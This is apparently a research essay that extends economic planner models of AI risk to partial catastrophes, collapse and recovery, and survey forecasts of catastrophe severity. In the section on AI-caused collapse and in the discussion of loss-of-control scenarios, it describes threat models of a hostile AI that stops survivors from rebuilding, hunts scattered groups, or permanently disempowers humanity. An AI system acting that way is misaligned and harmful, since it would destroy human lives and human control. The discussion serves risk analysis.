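Any ν between 0 and 1 makes the planner catastrophe averse, because each additional survivor is worth less than the one before. For such a planner, replacing extinctions with more frequent partial catastrophes raises the risk worth taking, even if the expected number of deaths stays the same. The same change lowers the risk worth taking for the catastrophe-accepting planner in the bottom row. With a cutoff of 4.9 percent, this planner accepts the 4 percent chance of extinction and rejects the 40 percent chance of losing a tenth of humanity. Applying an exponent from road accidents to billions of deaths is a very large extrapolation.

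Catastrophe aversion makes a planner accept a higher chance of a disaster that kills half of humanity because the table is built by fixing the harm of extinction and scaling everything else to it. If the planner instead fixes the harm of a single death and lets total harm grow with the number of deaths raised to the power 1.1, extinction in a world of eight billion people is about ten times as bad as the sum of the individual deaths. The cutoff for extinction then falls from 4.9 to 0.5 percent, and the acceptable chance of a disaster that kills half of humanity falls from 10 to about 1 percent.

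Some European regulators start from small accidents in a similar way. They limit how often accidents of each size may happen, and in stricter versions the permitted frequency falls faster than the death toll rises. How much faster depends on an exponent. If it is 2, an accident that kills ten times as many people must be a hundred times rarer. Rheinberger and Treich object that such limits have little theoretical basis, and extending them from industrial accidents to extinction would make the choice of exponent matter a great deal.

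### Fewer people and fewer ideas

So far the survivors have kept their old growth rate. In the growth models for which Jones is best known, living standards depend on the stock of ideas, and a larger population finds more of them. A simple version makes the growth rate of ideas proportional to

R · A^(−β)

where R is the number of researchers, A is the stock of ideas, and β now measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find. If half of the population dies, R halves and so does the growth rate of ideas. Growth later returns to its old rate if the population starts growing again as before, but the stock of ideas stays permanently below its old path by a factor of 0.5^(1/β). With β = 3, people eventually end up 21 percent poorer than they would have been.

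This gives a per-capita planner a weak reason to care about mass death. With gamma = 2 and 10 percent growth, a 21 percent drop in consumption from the first day reduces welfare by only 0.6 percent. The actual loss would be smaller because the shortfall in ideas would take decades to build up.

If AI does the research, even that reason largely disappears. In Growiec and Prettner's production model, human thinking grows with the population, while software's work grows with computing power. Once software can do every task and there is enough computing power per person, the human contribution becomes negligible. Half of humanity could then die without slowing growth, provided the machines kept running. As long as some essential tasks need people, human work remains a bottleneck and the deaths would slow growth.

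A planner who counts total welfare would still lose half of it in either case. The better AI becomes at replacing people in research, the more this planner and one who counts welfare per person disagree about a disaster that kills people but leaves the machines intact.

### Survivors who became richer

Martin and Pindyck cite two studies that give some support to the idea that plagues and pandemics can raise survivors' welfare over time. Nico Voigtländer and Hans-Joachim Voth (2013) studied Europe after the Black Death, which raised wages by leaving fewer workers for the same amount of land. Alwyn Young (2005) simulated the effects of AIDS in South Africa. In his simulation, orphans get less education, but lower birth rates and scarcer labour raise the consumption of later generations by more than enough to offset this.

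An AI catastrophe might not raise survivors' consumption in the same way. Land matters much less to a modern economy than it did to medieval farmers, and the influenza pandemic of 1918–19 left survivors' consumption roughly unchanged. Part of the gain in Young's simulation also comes from lower birth rates, which can occur without an epidemic.

Even where survivors got richer, the deaths were not a gain. Martin and Pindyck note that economists disagree about whether population growth is good or bad, but that societies go to great lengths to prevent deaths. A higher average does not measure what the victims lost, so a better test is whether people would have accepted the gamble beforehand. With gamma = 2, a gamble with equal chances of dying and of becoming 26 percent richer has an expected utility of 3.1, compared with 6 for refusing it.

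No inheritance could make up the difference, because the survivors' utility would have to double to 12 but cannot exceed 7. With log utility, each survivor would have to become about 400 times richer.

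## How much is lost if civilisation collapses and then recovers?

A *recoverable collapse* is a severe fall in population and production after which survivors eventually rebuild, so some of the loss is temporary. The welfare lost depends on how fast they rebuild and how much weight the planner gives to the years after recovery.

### The value of a temporary loss

Suppose a catastrophe kills a share x of the population, and the gap between the actual population and its old path then closes at a rate of k a year. After t years the missing share is x · e^(−kt). If everyone's welfare is constant and the planner discounts the future at a rate of r a year, the missing welfare adds up to x/(r + k). The whole future without the disaster is worth 1/r, so

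loss share = x · r / (r + k)

If the population never recovers, k is zero and the loss share is x. If r and k are both 2 percent, the loss share is half of x. (In Jones's second model with gamma = 2, it is 49 percent of x, because AI makes later years slightly better than early ones.) If r is instead 0.05 percent, the loss share is about 2 percent of x, since nearly all of the future comes after the recovery.

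The formula assumes that survivors live as well as before, which is unlikely in a collapse. But the error is limited as long as their lives are worth living. Even if their welfare fell to zero and recovered at the same rate as the population, the loss share would be r/(r + k), twice what the formula gives for a disaster that kills half of humanity.

Recovery may also take a long time to begin, so *Projections of Earth's Technosphere* (2026), which models civilisations that collapse and rebuild, includes a recovery delay. If the population stays down for T years and then rebounds at once, the loss share is x · (1 − e^(−rT)). For a very patient planner, with r at 0.05 percent, a delay of 100 years gives a loss of 5 percent of x. A delay of 5,000 years gives a loss of 92 percent of x, almost as much as if the population never recovered.

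### Why patience makes extinction stand out

If the discount rate r is low, the formula implies, as Parfit argued, that extinction is far worse than losing 99 percent of people, because it prevents later generations. With k at 2 percent, killing 99 percent of people has a loss share of about 50 percent when r is 2 percent, and 2.4 percent when r is 0.05 percent. At the lower rate, the deaths of the last 1 percent account for nearly all the harm of extinction.

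A longtermist, someone who gives great weight to the distant future, may therefore find a binary extinction term adequate. If r is 0.05 percent, a collapse that kills half of humanity, followed by recovery at 2 percent a year, must be about 80 times as likely as extinction to add as much to the expected loss. If r is 2 percent, it need only be four times as likely.

For someone who cares only about people now alive, recovery does not reduce the loss, because the people who repopulate the world have not been born yet. The loss share stays at half, and a binary term omits a large loss.

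Patience also shrinks the benefit of faster growth, which is mostly that people get rich sooner. In Jones's second model with gamma = 2, 10 percent growth and unchanged mortality, lowering r from 2 to 0.05 percent cuts the acceptable extinction risk from 4.9 to 0.28 percent. The acceptable risk of the collapse that kills half of humanity rises only from 20 to 23 percent. So the longtermist planner is much more cautious about extinction than a less patient one but about as willing to risk a collapse, provided that recovery is certain.

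### If recovery fails or leaves a worse world

Let f be the chance that the population never recovers. The loss share becomes

x · [f + (1 − f) · r / (r + k)]

The table applies this to a disaster that kills half of humanity, with k at 2 percent. The last column assumes the population is certain to recover, but that everyone's welfare is permanently 5 percent lower afterwards.

| Discount rate | Certain recovery | 10% chance of no recovery | Recovery, but life is 5% worse |
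|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 25% | 27.5% | 28.8% |
| 0.5% | 10% | 14% | 14.5% |
| 0.05% | 1.2% | 6.1% | 6.2% |

A one in ten chance that civilisation fails to recover barely matters to the planner in the top row. For the planner in the bottom row, it multiplies the loss by five and cuts the acceptable chance of collapse from 23 percent to less than 5 percent. If failing to recover means that the survivors eventually die out, the loss is even larger.

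Longtermists who disagree about recovery therefore have different priorities. *Modelling the odds of recovery from civilizational collapse* explains that some want to make preventing collapse a top priority, while others think recovery is already so likely that the effort should go to preventing extinction or dystopia instead. According to the reference entry *civilizational collapse*, the philosopher Toby Ord treats unrecoverable collapse as one of three main types of existential catastrophe.

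Haydn Belfield examines the question in *Collapse, Recovery, and Existential Risk*, a chapter of *How Worlds Collapse*. In a comment on Happier World's *What If 99% of Humanity Vanished?*, he wrote that extinction after a collapse and a collapse without recovery are both unlikely but cannot be ruled out. He thinks it matters more which ethical and political systems would dominate a recovered world, since those systems could be much worse for later progress than today's. The last column of the table suggests why a longtermist might agree.

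### Would the survivors die out?

The most detailed work on this question is Luisa Rodriguez's *What is the likelihood that civilizational collapse would directly lead to human extinction?* (2020). She judges extinction within about a generation to be exceedingly unlikely if a catastrophe kills 50 percent of people and leaves infrastructure and climate intact, very unlikely if it kills 90 percent and causes a nuclear winter, and fairly unlikely if it kills 99.99 percent with similar damage. Her best guess is that extinction becomes more likely than not somewhere between 80,000 and 8,000 survivors.

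Her argument starts from a minimum viable population of 100 to 1,000 people. One to two billion people are subsistence farmers, many of whom already know how to live without modern supply chains. Others would have a "grace period" to learn while living on stored food and whatever was left in shops. Those supplies would last billions of people a year at most, but could last a much smaller population a decade or more.

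Survivors would also be scattered, which makes extinction less likely. Suppose eight million people live in 800 groups of 10,000, and each group has a 99 percent chance of being wiped out. If the groups' fates are independent, the chance that all of them die is 0.99^800, or about 1 in 3,000. With 80 groups of 100,000 the chance is 45 percent, and with eight groups of a million it is 92 percent, although it is hard to believe that a group that large would have a 99 percent chance of being wiped out. Rodriguez acknowledges that the calculation understates the risk if the groups' fates are correlated.

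Rodriguez's reassurance about extinction doesn't rule out a collapse that kills nearly everyone who survived the initial event. In her first case, she doubts that civilisation would collapse everywhere, but if it did, she expects fighting over supplies and starvation to reduce the four billion survivors to between 10 and 100 million. The x in the formula would then be about 99 percent instead of 50.

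Rodriguez also describes some contrary evidence, from well-equipped European explorers who starved in places where local people were thriving, because the explorers did not know how to live there. She replies that survivors of a collapse would have books, tools and neighbours who farm. That seems right for many survivors, but she says she spent only a few hours researching each of her sections on survival and conflict.

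### How long rebuilding might take

Past populations have often recovered within a few centuries. A Happier World, summarising a chapter of William MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future*, reports that the Black Death killed between a quarter and a half of Europeans and that the population took two centuries to recover. If recovery means closing 95 percent of the gap, the gap closed at a rate k of about 1.5 percent a year.

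Florian Jehn's *How long until recovery after collapse?* (Existential Crunch, 2024) describes a study by Riris and colleagues that used radiocarbon dates to trace populations over 30,000 years. Most declines took 100 to 500 years to reverse, which implies a k of roughly 0.6 to 3 percent. Societies that declined more often recovered faster, so Jehn suspects that modern civilisation might recover more slowly because it has had little practice.

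These were mostly regional disasters, and people elsewhere could trade, migrate or pass on what they knew. Hiroshima regained its population within a decade of the atomic bomb, but it had help from the rest of Japan. A Happier World notes that no collapse on record has killed more than 20 percent of the world's population.

If survivors lost both farming and industry, recovery would probably take much longer. Jehn estimates about 5,000 years, with a range of 3,400 to 8,500. This includes about 2,000 years to establish agriculture, 2,500 to develop a complex pre-industrial state and 500 to industrialise. He assumes favourable conditions throughout and combines stages from different regions. He expects a return to pre-industrial society if the environment remains suitable, but is unsure whether the survivors' descendants would industrialise again.

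In a rough draft written in 2019 and 2020, Rodriguez based her estimate of recovery time on how long it took to get from the first farms to the first factories. Her best guess is that repeating this would take about 10,000 years, and her pessimistic estimate is 90,000. She expects leftover machines and knowledge to make recovery 3 to 90 times faster, which gives 100 to 3,700 years on the best guess and 1,000 to 33,000 on the pessimistic one.

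From this, Rodriguez derives a 97 to 99.99 percent chance of recovery. She assumes that only a natural extinction can prevent recovery, and sets the yearly chance of one at 1 in 870,000, based on how long the genus *Homo* has survived. The calculation therefore leaves out the possibility that people survive but never industrialise again, which is the outcome at issue. She published the draft with a warning that parts of it were probably wrong and that she now considered stagnation somewhat more likely.

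A planner who discounts the future only for a 1 in 870,000 annual chance of extinction would lose 0.6 percent of x to a 5,000-year delay, while one who discounts at 2 percent a year would lose almost all of it. Researchers could therefore narrow the range of recovery times considerably without changing either planner's conclusion.

#### Knowledge, fuel and climate

Rodriguez is fairly optimistic that agriculture would re-emerge after a collapse, because people invented it independently in several places once the climate stabilised after the last ice age. The industrial revolution happened only once, which isn't enough to tell whether it was likely. Some historians think ancient Rome or Song-dynasty China came close to one, while others think Britain had a rare combination of cheap energy, high wages and a culture of invention.

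Survivors would at least know that industry is possible. They could study abandoned engines and melt down refined metal instead of mining ore. But working technology depends heavily on skills that books don't fully convey. Once everyone who had run a power station was dead, its instructions might be hard to use.

Fuel could be a harder problem. People have already burned much of the easily reached coal, and A Happier World reports that without it, 80 million survivors would have great difficulty industrialising. A commenter on Jehn's article argues that there might be no second industrial revolution, because the first depended on energy that can't be replaced. Jehn regards fuel as a handicap of uncertain size.

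Rodriguez became less confident mainly because of the climate. Extreme warming could make farming harder than it was for the first farmers, and temperatures might not return to present levels for hundreds of thousands of years.

#### A smaller world

The population might also stop growing long before it returned to its pre-collapse path. CEARCH's *Population After a Catastrophe* argues that survivors would keep much of their preference for small families. If women had four surviving children each, a world of one billion could reach eight billion within three generations, but at medieval growth rates it would take about 2,000 years. If survivors reindustrialised quickly, fertility would fall again before the population had recovered.

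If a fraction of the gap never closes, the formula gives the same loss as if recovery had that probability of failing completely. Suppose the population falls from eight billion to one billion and recovers only to four billion, so that four sevenths of the gap remain. With r at 0.05 percent and k at 2 percent, the loss share is 51 percent, compared with 2 percent for a full recovery. A planner who counts only average welfare would ignore the missing people.

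CEARCH also expects the population to decline even without a catastrophe, which would make the permanent gap smaller than this example suggests. Groups with large families might eventually reverse the decline, though CEARCH points out that children don't always inherit their parents' preferences and that such groups tend to become less distinctive as they grow. It adds that the societies most likely to regrow fully may do so through authoritarian government or rigid roles for women, or, more hopefully, through a stronger concern for the future.

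### When AI caused the collapse

A hostile AI that kept running after a collapse could stop the survivors from rebuilding, whereas survivors of a plague or a nuclear war would face no such opponent. Soares expects such an AI to prevent people from building a rival, and a society that recovered far enough to make computer chips could build one. The AI might leave scattered farmers alone for centuries and intervene only when they began to industrialise. People could then survive and rebuild towns while remaining permanently disempowered, so avoiding one of the endpoints that Sienicki and Sienicki distinguish doesn't mean avoiding the others.

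Rodriguez's argument about scattered groups also becomes much weaker. A drought in one region doesn't affect groups elsewhere, but an AI searching for survivors could threaten them all. If there is a 10 percent chance that a single cause kills every group, the extinction risk is at least 10 percent, however many groups there are.

An AI that still needed people to run its power stations would probably fail if civilisation collapsed. The survivors could then rebuild much as they would after any other disaster, perhaps with help from any harmless AI systems that still worked. But as they recovered, they would regain the ability to build dangerous AI. If AI has a 10 percent chance of causing extinction and a 10 percent chance of causing a collapse, and people recover fully from each collapse and then face the same risks again, the chance that humanity eventually goes extinct is 0.10/(1 − 0.10),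 or about 11 percent.

The collapse therefore has a loss share of about 11 percent even for a planner who does not discount the future, because the survivors regain only an 89 percent chance of the successful AI future. The formula for temporary losses omits this loss because it assumes that recovery returns people to the path they would have followed if AI had gone well. The loss would be smaller if the survivors built AI more safely the second time, and larger if another disaster struck while they were rebuilding. *fruit picking as an existential risk* lists the yearly risk of non-AI catastrophes among the things a comparison would need, and calls sensible modelling extremely hard.

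One contributor to the discussion *irrecoverable collapse* worries that a collapse could lead to global totalitarianism or to AI with worse values. Another replies that any global government would need advanced technology and a highly organised society, so global totalitarianism could arise only after a good deal of recovery. The danger would still matter a great deal to a patient planner, because a government with powerful AI might stay in control for a very long time.

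## What severity distribution do forecasts imply?

So far, the probabilities of extinction and of smaller catastrophes have been assumptions or one person's guesses. Several surveys have asked larger groups for these probabilities, but usually for only one or two sizes of catastrophe. Each answer gives one point on the severity distribution, and even one or two points constrain the expected number of deaths.

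### Two points from a tournament

The best-known figures come from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. The institute's announcement of the results, *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, divides the participants into experts on particular dangers and superforecasters, people with a record of accurate short-term predictions. They argued in teams and competed for money, but Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* reports that the discussions changed few minds and the two groups' forecasts stayed far apart.

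Tournament participants estimated the chance that each danger would kill at least a tenth of the world's population within five years and the chance that it would cause extinction, as Ezra Karger of the institute explains in 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*. The tournament counted fewer than 5,000 survivors as extinction.

The median expert gave a 12 percent chance that AI would cause a catastrophe by 2100 and a 3 percent chance that it would cause extinction. The median superforecaster gave 2.1 percent and 0.4 percent. The tournament ended a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so these forecasts are now mainly of historical interest, but few later surveys have asked about both outcomes.

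Taken at face value, the expert figures imply a 9 percent chance of a catastrophe that kills at least a tenth of humanity but leaves survivors. If all these catastrophes kill exactly a tenth, the expected death toll, including the 3 percent chance of extinction, is 3 + 9 × 0.1, or 3.9 percent of humanity. If they kill nearly everyone, it is about 12 percent. Partial catastrophes account for 23 percent of the expected deaths in the first case and 75 percent in the second.

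Jones's planner, with gamma = 2 and 10 percent growth, accepts an expected loss of up to 4.9 percent. If the loss share equals the share of people killed, this cutoff falls within the 3.9 to 12 percent range that the forecasts imply. Given a 3 percent chance of extinction and a 9 percent chance of a partial catastrophe, the planner should then refuse AI if partial catastrophes kill more than about 21 percent of people on average (3 + 9 × 0.21 ≈ 4.9). Nobody asked the experts for that average, so their forecasts don't settle whether the planner should accept AI.

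| What the partial catastrophes look like | Average share killed | Expected deaths | Planner's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| All kill a tenth | 10% | 3.9% | Adopt |
| A power law joins the two forecasts | 30% | 5.7% | Refuse |
| All kill half | 50% | 7.5% | Refuse |
| All kill nearly everyone | 100% | 12% | Refuse |

The power law is convenient because it is the smoothest simple curve through both points, but that is a weak reason to think it is right. The first row is closer to the truth if most AI disasters that pass the 10 percent mark are pandemics that only just pass it, while the last row is closer if many are takeovers that leave few survivors.

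The superforecasters' forecasts imply expected deaths of 0.6 to 2.1 percent of the population, with partial catastrophes accounting for 32 to 82 percent of those deaths. The planner adopts AI anywhere in this range, so the severity of partial catastrophes doesn't change the decision. With gamma = 4, though, the cutoff falls to 1.0 percent, and the planner should refuse if partial catastrophes kill more than about 35 percent of people on average.

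None of these ranges counts disasters that kill less than a tenth of humanity, which could in principle add a lot. The experts left an 88 percent chance of no AI catastrophe by their definition, and that 88 percent includes the chance of a disaster that kills 9 percent of people.

### What later forecasts add

The Forecasting Research Institute now runs a regular survey, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel. Between May and June 2026, it asked about the same 10 percent threshold, with separate answers for slow and rapid AI progress by 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI can match or surpass the best people at both mental and physical tasks, while in the slow one it is only a capable assistant.

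The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports the median expert's probabilities that AI directly causes such a catastrophe:

| AI progress by 2030 | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The institute reports no matching figures for extinction, so each scenario gives only one point on the curve. By 2100, expected deaths are between 1 and 10 percent of humanity under rapid progress, and between 0.2 and 2 percent under slow progress. With a cutoff of 4.9 percent, the planner should refuse the rapid scenario if its catastrophes, including extinctions, kill more than 49 percent of people on average. If a quarter of those catastrophes were extinctions, as in the experts' 2022 figures, the planner should refuse only if the others killed more than about 32 percent on average.

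The same survey asked about much smaller disasters. The median expert gave a 62 percent chance, and the median superforecaster a 70 percent chance, that by 2050 AI would cause an event that killed at least 50 people or did $100 billion in damage. In 2022, superforecasters had put the chance of AI killing a tenth of humanity far lower than experts did. If they still do, they think the smaller disasters are fairly likely but expect a much smaller share of them to reach that scale than experts do.

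A power law that also covers the small events has to pass through the experts' 62 percent for those events and their 5 percent for a catastrophe by 2050 under rapid progress. It falls very slowly, because it has to stretch from 50 deaths to more than 800 million. Extended to the death of everyone, it would make about 70 percent of the catastrophes extinctions. It also treats a cyberattack that costs $100 billion and kills nobody as if it had killed 50 people.

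On Metaculus, a website where anyone can submit forecasts, an estimate from around the time of the tournament gave AI a 4 percent chance of causing a catastrophe by 2100. At that probability, severity makes no difference to a planner whose gamma is 2, because the expected loss would stay below 4.9 percent even if a catastrophe were certain to kill everyone.

In 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 11 people who were concerned about AI and 11 skeptics. *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* reports that the median probability of an existential catastrophe by 2100 was 20 percent in the concerned group and 0.12 percent among the skeptics. Both groups gave higher probabilities to the death of more than 60 percent of humanity within five years, at 32 percent for the concerned group and 1 percent for the skeptics.

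If AI causes all of those deaths and every existential catastrophe kills nearly everyone, the expected toll is 27 to 32 percent of the population for the concerned group and 0.6 to 1 percent for the skeptics. Both ranges are narrow because the threshold is high, but they omit events that kill fewer than 60 percent. Partial catastrophes account for at least four fifths of the skeptics' expected deaths and at most 38 percent of the concerned group's. Yet a better estimate of the size of partial catastrophes would not change either group's decision. It would matter most to people with intermediate views, such as the experts in the tournament.

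### When a survey merges extinction and disempowerment

The research group AI Impacts surveyed AI researchers in 2023. One question, quoted in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), asked about the chance of AI causing "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 5 percent and the mean was 16.2 percent.

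AI Impacts collected answers for its latest survey round in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. The Hungarian business news site Portfolio reports in *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) that the median answer to this question had doubled to 10 percent and the mean was 18.3 percent. Across three versions of the question, 51 percent of researchers gave the worst outcomes at least a 10 percent chance, and 26 percent gave them at least a 25 percent chance.

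Comfortable disempowerment causes no loss in Jones's utility function, so a 10 percent chance of extinction or disempowerment could mean an expected loss of zero to 10 percent. The planner should adopt AI if extinction makes up less than 49 percent of that probability. Someone who thinks disempowerment is nearly as bad as extinction should reject AI however the probability is split between the two. The survey question combines both outcomes, so collecting more answers to it wouldn't reveal the split.

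The merged question also leaves out every partial catastrophe that people recover from. A pandemic that killed 40 percent of humanity would not count if the survivors rebuilt and kept control. The survey's number can therefore overstate the risk of extinction while understating expected loss.

Informal lists of individual estimates mix definitions even more. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) notes that "doom" can mean existential catastrophe, extinction or permanent disempowerment. Its list includes Paul Christiano's 46 percent estimate that humanity will irreversibly ruin its future in any way, which is more than twice his estimate for mass death.

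### Why the numbers don't combine easily

The calculation from the tournament subtracted the median chance of extinction from the median chance of catastrophe. This can go badly wrong. Suppose three forecasters give these answers, in percent:

| Forecaster | Catastrophe | Extinction | Partial catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12 | 11 | 1 |
| B | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| C | 20 | 1 | 19 |
| Median | 12 | 3 | 1 |
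| Mean | 12 | 5 | 7 |

The two medians match the experts' figures and differ by 9 points. But the median forecaster gives partial catastrophes a probability of only 1 percent, and the mean is 7 percent. The 23 to 75 percent range is therefore what a person with both median views would believe, and it may not match any participant's beliefs.

Means, unlike medians, can be subtracted correctly. A planner who gives each forecaster equal weight also needs means, because the group's expected loss is then the average of the individual expected losses. But a few very high answers can dominate a mean. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, the median was almost exactly Jones's 4.9 percent cutoff, while the mean was more than three times as high.

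Samotsvety (2024), a group of forecasters, combines its members' forecasts using the geometric mean. For accidents with biology or chemistry, its forecasters gave 10, 2 and 0.8 percent, and the group reported 2.6 percent, which is between the median of 2 and the ordinary mean of 4.3. The choice of method matters most when people disagree widely, as they do. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, attribute about half of the total variation in the panel's forecasts to disagreement between experts and the other half to each expert's own uncertainty.

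#### Slow disasters and late ones

The tournament's definition of catastrophe uses a five-year window, which leaves out gradual deaths. Astral Codex Ten notes that the Mongol conquests and the Black Death may each have killed about 20 percent of the world's population, but over decades, so it is unclear whether either would count. An AI that let humanity die out over a century would eventually cause an extinction but might never cause a catastrophe under this definition.

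Long horizons create the opposite problem, because Jones's second model assumes that any catastrophe happens immediately, while half of the panel's 10 percent risk under rapid progress falls after 2050. Suppose the world adopts AI in 2030 and each period's added risk arrives halfway through the period. If every catastrophe were an extinction, the discounted expected loss would be 6.4 percent instead of 10. The planner would then refuse AI only if catastrophes killed more than about three quarters of people on average, instead of 49 percent.

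#### Risks without benefits

Jones's p is the chance of catastrophe if society adopts an AI that raises growth to 10 percent. The tournament's forecasts average over all futures, including those in which AI disappoints, so p could be much higher than those forecasts.

The two scenarios of the 2026 panel partly solve this, but each scenario also needs its own cutoff. A 2 percent risk under slow progress is below the cutoff of 4.9 percent, but that cutoff assumes 10 percent growth, which an AI that only assists people would probably not bring. If it raised growth from 2 to 3 percent, the cutoff for gamma = 2 would be 1.5 percent. A 2 percent risk of a catastrophe that killed 80 percent of people on average would then be too large to accept.

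Counting health benefits, however, raises the cutoff. The next wave of the survey asked about them separately, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* includes a ten-year rise in life expectancy among the possible gains from rapid progress. Raising life expectancy in Jones's model from 100 to 110 years, along with 10 percent growth, lifts the cutoff from 4.9 to 9.3 percent, though some of that rise comes from counting a larger population. At that cutoff, the panel's 10 percent would be too high only if nearly every catastrophe killed nearly everyone.

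AI might also prevent other disasters. Under rapid progress, the median expert put the chance of a catastrophe from any cause by 2100 at 15 percent and attributed about two thirds of that to AI. If the remaining risk would be the same without AI, it lowers welfare by the same proportion in both worlds and does not affect the planner's comparison. If AI reduced that risk, the planner could accept more risk from AI itself.

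#### Who answers, and what they think the question means

About 10 percent of the researchers invited to the latest AI Impacts survey responded. Its organisers think employees of the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because these companies now publish less at the conferences where the survey found its names. A self-selected audience can give very different answers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* describes a survey at a Harvard event, where respondents' answers to a question adapted from AI Impacts averaged 50.5 percent before the event.

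Forecasts also depend on how a question is worded. In the latest AI Impacts survey, researchers expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042, but did not expect it to be possible to automate every occupation until 2098. The two descriptions sound similar, and the organisers could not fully explain the 56-year gap. Answers to a question about the end of humanity may also be sensitive to wording, so they warrant similar care.

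Experts on the LEAP panel predicted what share of their fellow panellists would choose each scenario for AI progress, as a commenter on *Introducing LEAP* noticed. Those shares are not probabilities of the scenarios, so an expert could be 99 percent sure that 30 percent would choose the slow scenario without giving that scenario a 30 percent chance. The institute at first reported the shares as probabilities, and later corrected this.

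### Estimating losses one scenario at a time

Another approach is to take particular disasters and assess how much each would destroy. In *The Loss of Control Playbook*, Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, collect 12 scenarios from the literature on loss of control. They rate each one on its severity and how hard it would be to stop.

The results fall into three degrees of severity. A *deviation* does too little economic damage to count as a national-level event in US risk assessments. A *bounded* loss of control does great damage, but people can contain it, perhaps at great cost. A *strict* loss of control is permanent and as severe as possible, and ends in extinction.

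The middle category corresponds to the partial catastrophes that most surveys skip. But Stix and colleagues give no probabilities, so their scenarios show which sizes of loss people have imagined but not how likely each is. They also use economic damage to place scenarios on both scales, which makes it hard to distinguish a short, severe disaster from a milder, permanent one. They leave out disempowerment because it is too uncertain to place.

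*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* reports the probabilities that experts assigned to five levels of severity, from negligible to catastrophic, for each of 24 risks. On average, they gave dangerous AI capabilities a 21.5 percent chance of reaching the catastrophic level between late 2025 and late 2030 if governments and companies carry on as usual. That is more than 20 times the 1 percent chance the panel gave to a catastrophe by 2030 under rapid progress.

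Most of the gap probably comes from the definitions. The top level starts at a million deaths or $100 billion in losses and has no upper limit, so it covers both a bad epidemic and extinction. The expected death toll would be about 0.003 percent of humanity if every such event killed exactly a million people, and 21.5 percent if each killed everyone. Some of the events might kill nobody, because financial damage or a worldwide collapse of democracy can also reach the top level.

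The study acknowledges that its thresholds may not match in severity. An authoritarian regime that nobody could remove, for example, might be closer to 100 million deaths than to one million. The study also warns that the 24 probabilities do not show how likely at least one catastrophe is, because the experts did not estimate that chance and the catastrophes are probably correlated.

### How an insurer would model AI disasters

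Insurers often have to price disasters that have never happened. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) begins with an exercise that the US government sets for companies selling terrorism insurance. A car bomb spreads radioactive caesium from a specific street corner in Atlanta, on a specific Tuesday, with the wind from the southwest. Each company has to estimate what it would pay for property damage, lost business and injured workers.

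Carpenter and colleagues propose doing this regularly for AI. One team writes detailed scenarios, and a separate team of underwriters estimates how likely each one is and how much it would cost. Decision-makers then combine the results. Keeping the teams apart matters because people who have worked hard on a vivid scenario may come to think it likely.

The mathematics starts with a standard insurance model called a compound Poisson process. Total losses up to time t are

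X(t) = Z₁ + Z₂ + … + Z_N(t)

where N(t) is the number of disasters so far and each Z is the size of one loss. If disasters arrive at a constant rate λ and their average size is Z̄, expected losses are λ · t · Z̄. A disaster every 20 years that costs $200 billion on average, for instance, adds up to an expected $10 billion a year. This separates frequency from severity much as p and L̄ do in the expected-loss rule.

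The chance that a disaster is extreme then depends on the distribution of Z. In the simplest version, Z follows an exponential distribution, which has a thin tail. If AI disasters killed a million people on average, the chance that one killed more than ten million would be e^(−10), or about 1 in 22,000, and the chance of more than 100 million would be e^(−100). This choice practically rules out the extreme disasters that matter most here. Carpenter and colleagues treat it as a starting point and extend the model to a more flexible process.

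They worry most about disasters that nobody has imagined. They divide possible events into those that have happened, those that people have only imagined, and those that no one has imagined. Writing more scenarios moves events from the third group into the second, where underwriters can assess them. Anyone who relies on past events alone gives the second and third groups a probability of zero.

The process could also correct exaggerated fears, because a scenario may turn out to be very unlikely once every step is spelled out. But underwriters would still need probabilities for the scenarios, and there are no past AI takeovers to base them on. The simple model also fits extinction badly, since it assumes that disasters can keep happening.

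### What wars and epidemics suggest about the tail

The statistician Pasquale Cirillo and the risk analyst Nassim Taleb instead estimate the tail of the severity distribution from history. They studied about 2,000 years of wars in *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts* (2016) and 2,500 years of epidemics in *Tail risk of contagious diseases* (2020). They found that the death tolls of both have very fat tails.

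An ordinary power law fits such data awkwardly, because it gives some chance to death tolls larger than the world's population. Cirillo and Taleb solve this by stretching the scale before fitting the curve. If the smallest disasters are negligible and x is the share of humanity killed, the stretched size is approximately

z = −log(1 − x)

For small disasters, z is almost the same as x. As disasters get larger, z grows faster than x, reaching 0.69 when half of humanity dies, 4.6 when 99 percent does, and infinity when everyone does. A power law fitted to z therefore cannot predict more deaths than there are people.

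Cirillo and Taleb estimate tail exponents below 1 for war casualties, so the average toll would be infinite if population size did not limit it. They find that the average toll of past large wars is far below the true expected toll, since the worst possible war has probably not happened yet.

For illustration, suppose AI catastrophes that kill at least a tenth of humanity follow this kind of curve. With an exponent of 0.6, 32 percent of them kill more than half of humanity, 5 percent leave fewer than 5,000 survivors, and the average death toll is 42 percent of humanity. With an exponent of 0.9, the average is 31 percent. Multiplying these averages by the tournament experts' 12 percent probability of such a catastrophe gives expected losses of 5.0 percent of humanity, which is above Jones's cutoff, and 3.7 percent, which is below it.

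Both curves imply that extinction makes up 5 percent or less of catastrophes, compared with 25 percent in the experts' forecasts. The gap would make sense if experts think some AI systems would try to kill every survivor. Armies rarely have a reason to do that and viruses have no intentions, so a tail fitted to wars and pandemics seems more relevant to an engineered pandemic than to an AI takeover. Ancient death tolls are also uncertain, and the method doesn't estimate how often AI catastrophes will happen.

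### Questions a better survey would ask

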